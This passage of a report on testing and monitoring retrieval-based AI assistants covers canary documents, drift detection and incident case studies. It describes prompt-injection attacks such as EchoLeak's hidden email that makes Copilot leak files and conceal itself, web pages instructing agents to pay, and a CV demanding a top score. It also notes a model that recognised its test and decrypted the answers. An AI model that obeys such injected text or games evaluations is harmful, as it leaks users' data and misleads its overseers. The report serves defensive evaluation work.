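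A model can also repeat a deleted rule because it learned the rule in training. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) reports a test of three commercial RAG products on 18 questions whose answers were missing from the store, with each question asked three times. The products should have declined to answer, but OpenAI's answered 22.2% of the time, CustomGPT.ai's 16.7% and Google's 98.1%. Of Google's 53 answers, 33 were factually correct, so those 33 must have come from the model's own knowledge. The sample is small, and the researchers work for CustomGPT.ai.

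An invented fact helps distinguish answers based on a deleted page from answers the assistant made up. If the page said "31 months" and the assistant still gives that figure after the deletion, the old page survives somewhere, perhaps in the index or in the assistant's notes. If it gives some other figure, it has made one up.

### Keeping restricted documents from other users

The order of retrieval and permission checks greatly affects how often a system exposes unauthorised text. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 studies of RAG protection. In one, by Namboothiri, systems that checked permissions after retrieving passages exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. In another, checks inside the database cut leaks between customers from 0.2% of queries to none in 1,000, though by the rule of three the 95% upper limit on the true leak rate is still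 0.3%.

The evaluator should therefore look for the pay note in the retrieval log as well as in the answer. Anulum's *Counterfactual Canary Facts*, the documentation for a software tool, recommends both checks. The test should also include a conversation that a manager and a recruiter share. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) warns that restricted text can leak if the system doesn't check the permissions of everyone taking part.

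A canary document needs both a random code and an invented fact. The code is easy to detect automatically, and the fact can reveal a leak even when the assistant rewords it. In an experiment by Liu, Wang and colleagues, a filter on copied wording reduced long verbatim copying to zero, but an attacker with three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a small model.

### Obeying harmless instructions

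*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest live trial of embedded instructions, which tested people as well as models. ICML, a machine learning conference, looked for reviewers who had agreed not to use language models but did so anyway. For each submission, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF for any language model to include both phrases in its review.

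The organisers found 795 violations, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 reviewers. A person checked each one, and the organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001. Reviewers could have avoided detection by rewriting the text or removing the instruction, so the true number of violations was probably higher.

In experiments before the deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. Harmful injections succeed far less often against the best current models, probably because adding two phrases to a review hurts nobody and fits the task. If the assistant writes "copper lantern", text in a CV can clearly influence its output, but how often it does so can't be used to estimate how often a harmful instruction would work. A hidden request to rank the fictional applicant first would be closer to the real risk, and equally harmless in a vacancy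 with no real applicants.

### Detecting test material in training data

*reasons to care about canary strings* lists five models that have reproduced the BIG-bench string, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. This doesn't prove that they trained on the test itself, because blog posts about AI evaluation also contain the string. Google searches for the test questions instead of filtering by the string. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) adds that a developer who wants inflated scores can ignore the marker.

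Since models have already learned the BIG-bench canary string, an employer needs a private one to detect leaks of its own test material. If a model failed to reproduce the private string, that would be weak evidence that the material stayed private. In *The Secret Sharer*, inserting planted phrases frequently made them 1,000 times more likely than phrases left out of training, but the researchers' extraction methods were still far from recovering them.

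An employer may also want to know whether a supplier trains on the documents its assistant retrieves. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, propose uploading marked documents and giving good ratings to answers in an odd style, such as one with a particular series of emojis. If the supplier trains on these exchanges, the assistant should later be slightly more likely to answer in that style when a document carries the mark.

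The test used 100 simulated training runs for each of two datasets, and half of the runs broke the rule. On one dataset, the method detected 67% of the violations and wrongly flagged 10% of the compliant runs. If one supplier in 20 broke the rule, only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct. The canaries also made up 1% of the training data, which would be hundreds or thousands of exchanges, more than most employers could supply.

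### How many queries are enough

The formula for the chance of at least one successful attack also works for canary queries. If a fault affects 1% of relevant queries, 300 independent queries have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of revealing it at least once. For a leak that affects 0.2% of queries, the chance is only 45%. If the evaluator's checks recognise the 1% fault only 80% of the time it occurs, reaching 95% takes about 373 queries.

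At ten queries each working day, 300 queries take six weeks. A fault that affects 30% of queries has a 97% chance of showing up on the first day, but a 1% fault could go unnoticed for weeks. If the checking software wrongly reports a fault in 0.5% of queries, the chance of at least one false alarm in 300 queries is 78%, so the evaluator should repeat a failed query before acting on it.

Independence is the difficult condition to meet, as it is with ordinary test questions, so Kwok and colleagues use a different canary document for each question. Suppose the indexing software skips one file in 100. With 15 canary documents, the chance that it skips at least one is only 14%, and asking more questions about the same documents does not raise that chance.

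Extra canaries also provide limited help if only one document leaks. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) makes this point about stolen login details, where only the item the attacker takes can trigger an alert. If a folder holds 20 confidential notes and one canary, a leak of one random document has about a 5% chance of exposing the canary. With five canaries, the chance of exposing one rises to 20%.

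### What a clean result leaves untested

A correct answer about hoist cards shows that the assistant found one new page. It is little evidence that the assistant will correctly answer questions about the parental leave policy, which may be longer, contradict an older page, or sit in a folder with different permissions. The hidden instruction in the fictional CV is also simple, and a determined applicant might write a cleverer one.

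Canaries also can't show which real documents the assistant never reads. Kwok and colleagues ran all the queries that came with each of their four collections and found that 32% to 96% of the ordinary documents, depending on the collection, never reached the top five results. Evaluators write canary questions to reach their canaries, so the canaries can appear every time while an important policy page never does.

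### Pollution, ageing and recognition

A canary can displace a real passage from the top k results. When Kwok and colleagues put 50 planted documents in a store of 1,000, about 10% of ordinary queries returned different results. An older method, which uses invented links between real things, changed the results for over 80% of queries. In a larger test on a collection of policy documents, the planted documents changed no results.

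The employer can measure this effect in advance by running a few hundred past questions on a copy of the library with and without the canaries. It can then rewrite any canary that appears in the results. It should also search for each invented name, since Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't rigorously check whether a fictional name belongs to something real.

Canaries go stale when their dates and templates fall behind those of the real pages, or when the assistant saves the invented fact in its notes. Using a new fact for each deletion test avoids the second problem. Staff may also delete a page about a card nobody has heard of, and the evaluator could mistake the deletion for a fault in the index. The register lets the evaluator rule this out, as long as someone responsible for the library can see it.

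A model that recognises a canary document might behave better than usual. People have long been able to recognise decoys. *SoK* (2025), a review of honeypots, traces one detection technique to email spammers in 2004. In *Say Shibboleth* (2026), an AI attack agent identified 97% of honeypots when its prompt listed the signs to look for, but only 19% without the list. That agent was breaking into computers, so the result is only indirect evidence about an assistant reading CVs. But The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

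Careful writing makes canaries harder to spot. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* notes that tokens made from a template can stand out by their length or opening characters. Kwok and colleagues wrote canaries in the style of the surrounding documents, and the best of four automatic detectors found only 14% of them at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of real documents.

Some people object to hidden instructions in principle. In The Transmitter (2026), the scientist Atito calls them a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, replies that they are feasible and that researchers strongly supported them. The objection applies less to the recruitment assistant, because the evaluator is testing the employer's own software rather than trying to catch people.

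The lack of evidence is a more serious problem. Of the 118 studies that Liu, Wang and colleagues reviewed, 108 reported better protection, but 72 raised high concern about how they handled uncertainty. Researchers also nearly always tested their own defences. *Optional Traps* adds that few studies of decoys against AI agents include a comparison without decoys. None of the trials described here followed a company's canaries for months and counted the real faults they exposed before users noticed. An employer can gather some evidence itself by causing faults deliberately. For example, it could stop the index from updating for a day, or open the managers' folder to a test account in a copy of the system, and see whether the canaries trigger an alert.

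## Drift monitoring in running systems

Drift monitoring tracks a running system's ordinary documents, questions and answers, whereas canary documents test how it handles a few planted texts. A monitor raises an alarm when the ordinary data differ from a baseline by more than chance would explain. It can fail by raising false alarms or by raising justified ones too late, and most design choices reduce one of these problems but worsen the other.

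### Five signals

The employer could monitor five things, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Signal | How to measure it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the index | Compare a fingerprint of every file with the saved one | Whether a change affects any answer |
| Documents retrieved for fixed questions | Run the same 200 questions every night and compare the passages | Other questions, and relevant pages the retriever has never found |
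| Users' questions | Compare this month's questions with those in the evaluation | A new rule behind a familiar question |
| Outputs | Track refusals, rankings and scores from a judging model | Wrong answers that look normal |
| Human-checked correctness | Have recruiters check a random sample of answers | Rare errors, and small changes until many checks are complete |

*RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a live RAG system for researchers who deposit protein structures. Its software calculates a SHA-256 hash of each source file, a short code that changes if even one character does. If any hash changes, the software builds a new index alongside the old one and then swaps them. Hashes can't distinguish minor edits, such as a corrected comma, from important ones, such as a reversed rule.

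Tracking what a retriever returns for a fixed set of questions shows which passages have changed, but not which relevant pages it misses every time. *Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for those pages. A language model lists the topics an answer covers, writes questions about topics that may be missing, and runs those questions through the same retriever. Human reviewers checked a sample of 180 extra documents from live traffic and found that 73.9% added information.

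The method needs 250 to 500 model calls per audited question, so Joshi and colleagues recommend it for periodic samples, typically before a new index goes live. It is better at finding specific missing pages than at raising alarms. The average number of gaps differed by only 0.28 between a weaker and a stronger retriever, while the standard deviation across identical runs was 0.19.

Output scores have a different weakness, because the model that assigns them can change too. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems, warns that a supplier may replace this model without notice. The monitor therefore records which model assigned the scores in each run. It also records the mean score, the median and the share of low scores, and compares each run with baselines from two periods.

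The first four signals together can still miss a change in the law that nobody has entered in the library. Human checks can reveal it only if recruiters compare the answers with the law itself.

### Comparing old and new documents

Hashes work well for the policy library, where most pages stay the same from week to week. In the inbox, every application is new, so the employer needs to know whether recent applications as a group resemble those in the evaluation. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a common measure of this. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) gives the formula used here.

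1. The employer converts 300 applications from the evaluation and the latest 300 into vectors.
2. For any two vectors x and y, it calculates the similarity k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²). This is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The employer chooses σ in advance, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
3. It averages the similarity over all pairs of old applications, all pairs of new ones, and all pairs with one of each. Then MMD² = (old with old) + (new with new) − 2 × (old with new).
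4. It mixes all 600 applications, splits them at random into two groups of 300, and recalculates MMD². After 1,000 such splits, it raises an alarm if the real value is higher than 95% of the random ones.

If the three averages are 0.60, 0.64 and 0.57, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.57 = 0.10. If 95% of the random splits give less than 0.01, the new applications clearly differ from the old. Excess answer churn has the same structure but uses agreement between answers instead of similarity between vectors.

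*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that the results of such tests can depend on the vector representation. The number of documents in the test window also matters. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that larger windows generally detected more shifts in image data but took longer to fill. At 40 applications per working day, a window of 300 takes about a week and a half to fill.

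Applications arrive in waves, for instance when students graduate, but random splits also assume that document order doesn't matter. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) tested detectors whose thresholds came from shuffled data. On two real streams in their original order, 68% to 99% of runs produced a false alarm. Thresholds from unshuffled data removed the false alarms, but the detectors then missed nearly all the errors the researchers had introduced.

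### Why document drift is a poor alarm

*Still Fresh?* found that documents can change a great deal and still support nearly all the old test questions. An alarm that goes off at every such change will often be false.

*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) measured how many false alarms harmless changes can cause. In simulations of a system that returns a set of possible answers, Dubey and Huo changed the system's internal scores in three ways that left every error unchanged. A detector that monitored the scores raised an alarm in 14%, 96% and 97% of runs for the three changes, while one that monitored the errors did so in 0.3%.

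A harmful change can also be too small to detect from an average. If one page is added to a 10,000-page library, the MMD² between the old and new libraries is at most 2/10,001², or about 0.00000002, regardless of what the page says or how many questions retrieve it.

Averages of answer quality can hide local problems, just as average accuracy hid many changed answers in Ning and Li's experiment. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a mild loss of quality in one topic. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the loss, but one that pooled all topics never detected it at any of three sampling rates. Suppose a new page makes the recruitment assistant fail on half of all overseas diplomas, which appear in 2% of applications. If its error rate was 2% before, the overall rate rises only to about 3%, even though the rate for overseas diplomas is now 50%.

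Separate monitoring leaves the employer with little data on overseas diplomas, since only about four arrive each week. Each extra group also adds another chance of a false alarm unless the employer makes every group's threshold stricter. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose separate tests for changes in the data and for loss of performance. For a document store, the data test is most useful for choosing which answers to check. When a page changes, the employer can check the answers to questions that retrieve it.

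### The cost of checking answers

Suppose the assistant's error rate was 2% in the evaluation and the employer wants to know if it has risen to 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 2%, and wants an 80% chance of an alarm if the rate is 4%. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the standard approach, which uses a normal approximation:

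n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) / (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 390

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and 80% targets. The employer would check 390 randomly chosen answers and raise an alarm if 13 or more were wrong. A 2% error rate would produce about 8 wrong answers on average, and a 4% rate about 16.

At 10,000 applications a year, the assistant processes about 40 per working day. The table shows how long the test takes if the error rate doubles just as checking begins.

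| Answers checked per working day | Working days needed | Applications processed meanwhile | Extra errors caused by the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78 | 3,120 | 62 |
| 10 | 39 | 1,560 | 31 |
| 20 | 20 | 800 | 16 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 8 |

At ten checks a day, the employer therefore waits about eight weeks for a batch of 390. Checking all 40 each day shortens this to two weeks but removes much of the reason for having an assistant. If the rate doubles halfway through a batch, that batch has only about a 40% chance of raising the alarm, and the employer may have to wait for the next one. Smaller increases take longer to detect. Telling a 3% rate from a 2% rate requires about 1,400 checks, or 28 weeks at ten a day.

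### Why daily tests raise false alarms

If the employer repeats the test every day on the latest answers instead of waiting for a full batch, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each test. When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% significance level gives a false alarm one time in 20. With an independent test every working day, the chance of at least one false alarm in four weeks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Daily tests usually share most of their data, so the chance rises more slowly than this.

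Li measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms about a language model that judges other models' answers. The judge regularly re-scored answers from a fixed set of 200 that also had human scores, and a standard test at the 5% level compared the judge's scores with the human scores after every new result. Among streams where nothing had changed, the test raised a false alarm on 75% in one dataset and 67% in another.

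### A test that allows constant checking

An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the employer looks. One such test imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets, before each check, that the error rate is above 2%. Dubey and Huo update the gambler's wealth like this:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (M − b)]

M is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The tolerated error rate, b, is 0.02 here. The employer must fix the bet size, λ, before each check and keep it at or below 1/b. With λ = 1.02, a wrong answer doubles the wealth and a right one reduces it by about 2%. The employer raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. Six wrong answers in the first 60 would be enough, because 2⁶ × 0.9796⁵⁴ is about 21.

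If the true error rate is 2% or less, the bets don't favour the gambler, so the average wealth can't rise above its starting value of 1. The chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, because otherwise the average would exceed 1. This result is known as Ville's inequality (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026, *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*).

The test detects a small increase no faster than a batch of 390 checks does. If the rate rises to 4% just as monitoring begins, the alarm takes 380 to 465 checks on average. But if it rises to 10%, the alarm takes about 60 to 73 checks, or six to eight working days at ten checks a day.

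A long quiet period slows this test because the gambler's wealth gradually shrinks. After 1,000 checks at a 2% error rate, the wealth is typically about 0.002, and recovering that loss at a 4% error rate takes about 800 more checks. CUSUM, a method from the 1950s, avoids this by resetting the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but its guarantee is weaker. Liu and colleagues explain that classical methods of this kind limit how soon a false alarm is likely to come, but one will eventually occur.

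Their method divides the starting money among gamblers who begin at different times, so that some still have their full stake when the change comes. The detection delay then grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period before the change, and they prove that no method with the same lifetime guarantee can improve on that rate. In tests on synthetic and image data, it detected changes two to five times faster than earlier betting methods when the change followed 4,000 to 8,000 quiet observations.

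### Delays and false alarms in experiments

Li compared three detectors after a real switch in the judging model, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which slightly raised most average scores. The table shows results for the first dataset.

| Detector | False alarms when nothing changed | Real change detected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test after every result | 75% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM | 8% | 8% |
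| Betting test | 3% | 97% |

The standard test's 73% is less useful than it looks, because its other alarms in these streams came before the change. The betting test took a median of 498 stream items to detect the change, or about 100 re-scored answers, since the judge re-scored an answer at every fifth item.

CUSUM detected more changes than the betting tests in Dubey and Huo's simulations, partly because they gave it the new error rate in advance. When errors rose from the tolerated 10% to 12.3%, CUSUM and a similar classical method detected 92% to 94% of changes within 5,000 questions, compared with 60% for a basic betting test and 76% for the version they recommend. But the classical methods' thresholds suited only runs of that length. Over 20,000 questions without a harmful change, the classical methods gave false alarms in 19% to 27% of runs, compared with 3.6% for the basic betting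 test.

Dubey and Huo also replayed scores from a small Qwen2.5 model on exam questions. Their monitor raised an alarm on all 210 runs with a harmful shift and on none of the 222 runs with a harmless shift or no shift. The runs lasted up to 5,000 questions with known answers. At ten a day, the employer would need two years to collect that many.

Restarting the monitor after every update to the document store would be a mistake. In a simulation with an update every 100 questions and an error rate 4 percentage points above the limit, monitors that restarted each time detected the problem in 0.6% or 4.5% of runs, depending on how they divided the allowance for false alarms. A monitor that never restarted detected it in 99.9% of runs.

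Detectors that need no checked answers can respond much sooner. Leong monitored the scores of four safety classifiers, models that label prompts as safe or unsafe, and detected 86.8% of shifts with an average delay of about 40 prompts. False alarms ranged from 2% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier, but became 5.4 times as common in mixed traffic unless Leong reset the thresholds. The shifts were unusually obvious because mostly harmful prompts replaced harmless ones. Leong points out that the experiment tested whether the method could detect a change in scores, not a fall in accuracy.

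### Detecting harm with few or no labels

A compromise is to have people check a few answers and a language model estimate the rest. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the human-checked answers to correct the model's average bias. The limit on false alarms then holds even if the model's estimates are poor, though poor estimates save less time.

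In a test on a question-answering model, each step supplied one answer with a human label and 15 without. The error rate crossed the limit at step 280. With human labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530, a delay of about 250 steps and therefore 250 human labels. Adding estimates for the unlabelled answers brought the alarm forward to about step 500. When GPT-4.1 supplied the estimates, it came at about step 450, which cut the delay by about a third. The researchers allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 25% in their standard setup, so an employer that wanted 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm.

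*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a detector designed to flag only changes that make a model worse. Its proof relies on assumptions about the kind of shift and the right answers. Those assumptions are hard to defend for a document store, where the right answers can change independently of the inputs. The employer could use such a detector to choose which answers to check, but the absence of an alert wouldn't show that the answers are still right.

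### What practitioners report

Running systems often lack even the basics that these methods require. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), published as NIST AI 800-4, surveys current practice through three workshops and a review of 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

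Drift falls under the category of functionality. Workshop participants asked how to detect when a model becomes stale, how to set a baseline, and how large a deviation should prompt action. They also lacked reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. According to the literature, such answers are often late, costly or unavailable. Participants also raised the question of how often to test. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others asked whether to retest after certain events or on a fixed schedule.

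The employer needs to run some tests when the document store changes and others on a regular schedule. An edit to the store can start a test automatically, but changes in the law or on the web may give no signal that a test is needed.

Rao and colleagues record problems reported by participants and in papers, but not how common each problem is. Their review ends in June 2025, before most of the detectors described here appeared. Even with better detectors, someone must still decide who will check the answers and what to do after an alarm. Even in healthcare, Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

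### What an alarm should trigger

One participant in the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan was once somebody detected an anomaly. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) observes that several recent detectors of harmful shifts come without procedures for responding to a shift. The employer should therefore decide how to respond before the assistant goes into use.

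| Alarm | First response | If the problem is real |
|---|---|---|
| Library files or index settings have changed | Retest on the new index before it replaces the old one | Keep the old index until staff fix the fault |
| Retrieved passages or outputs have changed | Run the affected questions several times on the old and new snapshots | Correct the page or roll back the index |
| Checked answers contain too many errors | Confirm the errors, then rerun the saved test on the saved snapshot | Roll back the index if a document is the cause, or else restrict the assistant |

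If a language model judges the answers, the employer should first check whether the judge has changed by having it rescore Li's fixed set of human-scored answers. A change in the recruitment assistant can't affect those scores. If the judge is stable but the assistant now fails its saved test on the saved snapshot, restoring old documents won't help, because the test already uses them.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends storing a version number and an indexing time with every passage, so that operators can restore an earlier version and see which version the model received. Operators who roll back also have to restore the matching encoder, because vectors from different encoders aren't compatible.

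A rollback is the right response to a faulty edit or a badly built index, although it can also undo correct edits that staff made at the same time. It doesn't help when the law has changed, because the older library is even further out of date. The employer can't roll back other people's websites, and restoring an old inbox would remove genuine applications.

In those cases the employer can restrict the assistant. The assistant might stop using web pages to check colleges, send every application with an overseas diploma to a recruiter, or show the relevant documents without ranking anyone. The employer can impose a restriction as soon as one serious error is confirmed, whereas a reliable estimate of the error rate may take another eight weeks. Neither a restriction nor a rollback helps applicants whom the assistant has already misjudged, so a recruiter should use the version records to find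 and review the rankings that relied on the faulty page.

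## Incidents caused by documents that arrived after testing

Some failures become known only when an outside researcher, a journalist, a user or an outage exposes them. Of the four cases here, one involved an inbox, two the open web and one a company's internal wiki. Some were demonstrations that hurt nobody, while others affected real customers. Press reports often don't make this difference clear.

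### An email that could make Copilot leak files

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the mail and files they have permission to read. Outsiders who can't query Copilot can still email an employee, and Copilot may later retrieve that email together with internal documents.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs what one such email could do. The email looked like a normal business request. When the employee later asked about something confidential, Copilot followed instructions in the email and wrote its answer in a form that made the employee's software send the confidential details to the attacker. The attack was "zero-click", meaning the employee didn't have to open a link or attachment. The email also instructed Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen nothing suspicious.

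Researchers at Aim Security built a working demonstration of EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft, which fixed the fault in May. The details became public in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which can only mean that the product was in commercial use, since there is no known victim.

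Copilot had this weakness before any hostile email arrived, so earlier testing could have found it, though a fixed set of known injections might well have missed it. Microsoft already had a classifier to detect injections, a filter to remove outside links, and a list of permitted web addresses. The classifier would have flagged a crude instruction, and the filter removed links written in the usual way but not in a less common one. The attack got past all three safeguards, even though each could have passed a simple test of its own.

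The repair did not end the problem for Copilot. Fadilpašić (2026) reports three more attack methods, together called ReLeak, in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*.

### A web page that changed search answers within a day

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a contest he had invented. The web had little information on the subject before then. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, were repeating the claim, as Germain explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

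Germain was following up a tip from a search specialist that businesses were doing the same thing. He found live examples in health and finance, including reviews of a medical product that drew on a fake study a company had put online.

Germain's own example was an easy one because, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out, hardly anybody searches for the subject, so one page could dominate it. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later invented a contest to try to take the title, the assistant still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because other pages had repeated his claim by then, including his BBC article, which said it was false. This fits the laboratory finding that poisoning works best where competing texts are scarce, although here the competing texts helped an earlier false claim beat a later one.

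No earlier test could have included Germain's page. But a canary page about a fictional college would have shown whether an assistant accepts a claim that appears on only one new site. Better testing might have changed little in this case, because both companies told Germain they already knew about the problem.

A similar failure had already affected a real user in August 2025, when Alex Rivlin, a Las Vegas estate agent, searched Google for a cruise company's phone number. According to Jacobs's *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers*, the AI Overview gave him a scammer's number, and fraudulent charges appeared on his credit card within a day. Notebookcheck adds that the card company blocked the charges, so he lost no money. Slashdot's *Google's 'AI Overview' Pointed Him to a Customer Service Number* says that a Washington Post reporter found the same number listed for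 other cruise lines in both Google and ChatGPT.

It is harder to say what caused Rivlin to lose his card details. Scammers have published fake helpline numbers for years, so the pages may have been online before Google last tested the feature. An ordinary list of search results might also have misled him.

### Pages written for AI agents

Agents that help programmers often search the web for documentation. In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described fraudulent sites made for such agents to find. One posed as software documentation and contained hidden instructions to buy a $3 licence key. Another imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions to treat the imitation as the authoritative site. Both used keywords to rank higher in search results.

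Nobody has shown that a working agent paid. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none for the amount the page requested. The page also asked human visitors for money, so a matching payment wouldn't have proved that an agent paid.

The evidence about agents' behaviour comes from Zscaler's own test. Its researchers gave an agent a browser and a payment tool, with no spending limit and no real money, and ran it with 26 models. With four of the models, the agent paid. The results show only how a test agent responded to real hostile pages, although Zscaler calls them "measurable real-world impact". The company sells software that detects such pages, so it has an interest in making the threat look serious.

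An evaluator could have tested for the first failure in advance by checking whether the agent pays for things its user never requested. Requiring a person to approve each payment would have prevented it, whatever the page contained. The DeBank test is harder for evaluators to deal with, because the result depended on which other pages the model received.

| Pages given to the model | Models that accepted the fake site |
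|---|---|
| The fake site and the official one | 0 of 26 |
| The fake site and other pages, without the official one | 1 of 26 (GPT-5.4) |
| The fake site alone | 1 of 26 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

All 26 models would have passed an evaluation in which the search returned the official site. If that site later dropped out of the search results, the evaluation would no longer apply. However, the differences are small and could be due to chance.

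### An outdated wiki page at Amazon

Amazon's retail engineers consult an internal wiki, part of which had gone out of date. In March 2026, Amazon disclosed that an AI tool had inferred inaccurate advice from the old material and that an engineer had followed the advice. This caused one of several recent incidents on the company's shopping website and app, with no attacker involved.

The incident seems to have exposed the error. How much the AI tool contributed is in dispute. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. According to the newspaper, an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer series of incidents, but somebody deleted that reference before a meeting.

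Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. It called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed systems that let one engineer's mistake spread too far. That is hard to reconcile with its own account, in which the mistake began with the tool's advice, though better safeguards might still have contained the damage. Amazon does not say which incident the wiki led to, so it may not have been the six-hour one.

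If Amazon had tested the tool while the wiki was current, the same advice would have been correct. A later test could have caught the error only if the evaluator had taken the right answers from the systems themselves rather than from the wiki. File fingerprints don't show that an unedited page is out of date. The tool could at least have warned engineers about pages that were overdue for review.

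### How common hostile text is on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026) provides the best measurement so far of how common prompt injections are on public web pages. The researchers searched 1.2 billion pages, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public web archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Many of the 27,860 matches were harmless, such as tutorials about the subject. The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about eight per million searched.

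Two other search services brought the total to 15,387. The table shows what the injections seemed to be for. Some had more than one aim.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
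| Steal data | 13 |

Much of this injected text comes from website owners who want to keep AI systems away or find out when one has visited. Only 48 of the injections promoted a job candidate. Most injections fail, at least on a simple task. When Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise affected pages, the models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials.

Eight pages in a million is a minimum, because the search could miss injections in other languages or unusual wording, pages behind a login, and text that a site shows only to AI agents. A particular assistant's risk also depends on which pages it reads. An assistant that read 50,000 random pages a year would meet 0.4 affected pages on average, but assistants read what a search engine returns, and the sites in the Zscaler case were designed to rank highly. Khodayari and colleagues also found elevated rates on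 job-listing sites, including some popular ones, which increases the risk for a recruitment assistant.

The study gives some idea of how quickly a saved copy of the web goes out of date. Among affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time. An evaluator who saved those pages in October 2024 would therefore have found no injection in about a third of them. Injections also disappear, and by January 2026, 34% of those placed in ordinary page elements had gone.

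Google, which has its own AI products, scanned several editions of the same archive. It found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search rankings, and text meant to guide or deter AI agents. Malicious injections were few and unsophisticated, but their number rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no counts, so the rise may have started from a very small base.

Private mail is much harder to survey. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes findings by Barracuda, an email security vendor. One real phishing email contained hidden text that could make an AI assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. Another example was a CV with a hidden instruction to score the candidate ten out of ten. Barracuda did not say how widespread the phishing campaign was.

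The earlier calculation for the employer's inbox assumed that 1% or 5% of applications contain an injection, but neither figure comes from a survey. The employer could roughly estimate its own rate by checking past applications for text that software can read but a person can't see, although this would miss visible instructions.

### What case reports leave out

A case report can establish that a failure is possible and how it happens. An evaluator can turn that into a new test, for example by sending the recruitment assistant a harmless version of the same kind of email. But case reports can't show how often the failure happens, because the number of published cases depends on several things that outsiders rarely know:

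published cases = attempts × success rate × share noticed × share made public

If victims notice half of successful attacks and make half of those public, one published case could represent four attacks. If both shares are a tenth, it could represent 100. The share noticed may be especially low for attacks like EchoLeak, which was designed so that the user wouldn't notice it. Microsoft said it had no evidence of misuse, which is reassuring only to the extent that its records would have shown any.

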